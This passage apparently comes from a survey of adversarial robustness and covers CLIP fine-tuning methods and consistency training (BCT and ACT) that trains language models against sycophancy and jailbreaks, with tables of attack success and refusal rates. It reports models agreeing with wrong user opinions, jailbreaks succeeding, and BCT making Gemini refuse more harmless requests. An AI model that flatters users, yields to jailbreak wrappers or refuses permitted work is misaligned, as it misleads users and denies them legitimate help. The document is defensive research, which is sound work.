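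Other successors combine a frozen original with text. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026) trains CLIP on attacked web images and their captions, and reaches 35.61% average zero-shot accuracy under attack at 1/255. Adding terms that regularise the attacked images' features and logits raises this to 38.39%. *Textual Response-Aware Guidance for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes these terms as matching the original model's features and predictions, so the frozen reference adds about 2.8 points. FARE had the best clean accuracy in that comparison. An earlier rival, from *Text-Guided Attention is All You Need for Zero-Shot Robustness in Vision-Language Models* (2024), scored 3.4 points lower than FARE on clean images and 23.8 points higher under attack.

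### Consistency training for language models

FARE protects only the image input. *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025) extends it to CLIP's text encoder, and *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) uses a frozen original to train language models against sycophancy and jailbreaks. Sycophancy is agreeing with a user's opinion even when it is wrong. A jailbreak is text that gets a model to fulfil a harmful request it would otherwise refuse. In both cases, the model often responds well to the plain request, so that behaviour can serve as the target when misleading text surrounds the same request.

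Let $q$ be the clean prompt, $w(q)$ the wrapped one, $\theta_0$ the original weights and $\theta$ the weights in training. Bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), a method from earlier work, first generates a response $y$ to $q$ with the original weights. It then trains the model to produce that response to the wrapped prompt, one token (a word or part of one) at a time:

$$-\sum_t \log p_\theta\big(y_t \mid y_{<t},\, w(q)\big)$$

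BCT's target is a particular text, so it omits the probabilities the original model gave to other tokens. In this respect, BCT is closer to training on labels than to distillation.

Activation consistency training (ACT), which Irpan and colleagues introduce, more closely resembles FARE. It matches the residual stream, the vector that each layer of the network updates for each token:

$$\mathbb{E}_{t,l}\,\big\|h_{\theta,t,l}(w(q)) - h_{\theta_0,t,l}(q)\big\|^2$$

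The average is over all layers $l$ and the final tokens $t$ that the clean and wrapped prompts share. Matching at every position made the model diverge in early experiments.

A preliminary test suggested that matching activations could work. In Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, overwriting the activations for the wrapped prompt with those for the clean prompt raised the rate at which the model avoided sycophancy from 49% to 86%. Overwriting one intermediate layer raised it to only 65%.

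### Effects on sycophancy

To reduce sycophancy, Irpan and colleagues trained five models on multiple-choice questions in which the user says they prefer a wrong answer. They tested the models on MMLU, a separate set of exam questions. The table shows, in per cent, how often each model avoided the wrong answer the user suggested and how often it answered the unmodified questions correctly.

| Model | Avoided, before | Avoided, BCT | Avoided, ACT | Accuracy, before | Accuracy, BCT | Accuracy, ACT |
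|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9 | 61.7 | 64.0 | 61.0 | 61.6 | 58.6 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4 | 80.0 | 82.4 | 76.9 | 78.7 | 77.7 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1 | 74.0 | 73.3 | 65.9 | 66.0 | 66.5 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8 | 79.5 | 80.1 | 81.4 | 82.3 | 83.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0 | 89.2 | 86.7 | 90.3 | 89.1 | 87.8 |

Both methods gained 10 to 15 points on the Gemma models and much less on Gemini, where ACT made no clear difference. The source of the responses also matters. Gemini's accuracy fell from 90.3% to 66.4% when it was trained on answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo, a much weaker model.

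### Effects on jailbreaks and needless refusals

The jailbreak training data included only examples in which the model refused the clean request and answered the wrapped one, which left 830 to 1,330 examples per model. Without this filter, the method could teach a model to be consistently unsafe. ClearHarm and WildGuardTest contain harmful requests inside jailbreaks, so lower numbers are better. For XSTest and WildJailbreak, which contain harmless requests that look harmful, the table gives the share of requests the model answered. "Older model" means ordinary fine-tuning on the responses of the previous model generation.

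| Model and training | ClearHarm, attack success | WildGuardTest, attack success | XSTest, answered | WildJailbreak, answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B, before | 76.4% | 55.5% | 93.0% | 97.1% |
| BCT | 11.0% | 18.4% | 93.0% | 89.4% |
| ACT | 56.3% | 38.7% | 94.2% | 100.0% |
| Older model | 6.1% | 17.4% | 83.3% | 69.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, before | 67.8% | 47.2% | 89.5% | 98.1% |
| BCT | 2.9% | 8.4% | 77.9% | 73.1% |
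| ACT | 52.2% | 24.0% | 81.4% | 95.2% |
| Older model | 11.2% | 13.9% | 82.6% | 87.5% |

BCT stops far more jailbreaks than ACT, but it also makes Gemini refuse many more harmless requests. Averaged over the two harmless sets, refusals rise from about 6% to 24%. These sets are small (86 and 105 prompts) and deliberately difficult, so the rates don't describe ordinary use. Irpan and colleagues expect that adding examples of harmless requests to the training data would reduce these refusals, but they didn't test this.

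The advantage of using a model's own responses is also less clear against jailbreaks than against sycophancy. On Gemma 3 27B, the older model's responses stopped slightly more jailbreaks than BCT but caused many more refusals. On Gemini, the older model's responses stopped fewer jailbreaks than BCT and caused fewer refusals.

Matching outputs (BCT) and matching activations (ACT) had quite different effects. On Gemma 3 4B, BCT increased the distance between the clean and wrapped activations, while ACT barely reduced the BCT loss. Using both together on Gemini gave about the same result as BCT alone.

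### Why a prompt has no radius

FARE searches for the worst perturbation within its radius, but consistency training has no such region to search, because a wrapper can be a short remark or several paragraphs and no small numerical distance defines which changes are permitted. The loss is an average over sampled wrappers instead of a maximum over a defined set, so even a loss of zero doesn't guarantee anything about a wrapper that training didn't include. Consistency training also has no direct counterpart to the guaranteed radius $m/L$.

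Requiring the same response can also be wrong, because added text can legitimately change what a user wants, whereas changing a few pixels should never change an image's label from cat to dog. Irpan and colleagues acknowledge that their models might learn to ignore too much of the prompt, and they did not test for this exhaustively.

The jailbreak tests mixed wrappers like those in training with new ones, which is some evidence that the training generalises. But the prompts were fixed in advance, and nobody designed an attack against the trained models. Maloyan (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, reports that targeted attacks defeat the built-in safeguards of models that grade other models' answers. The 2.9% success rate on Gemini is therefore best read as a lower bound on what a determined attacker could achieve.
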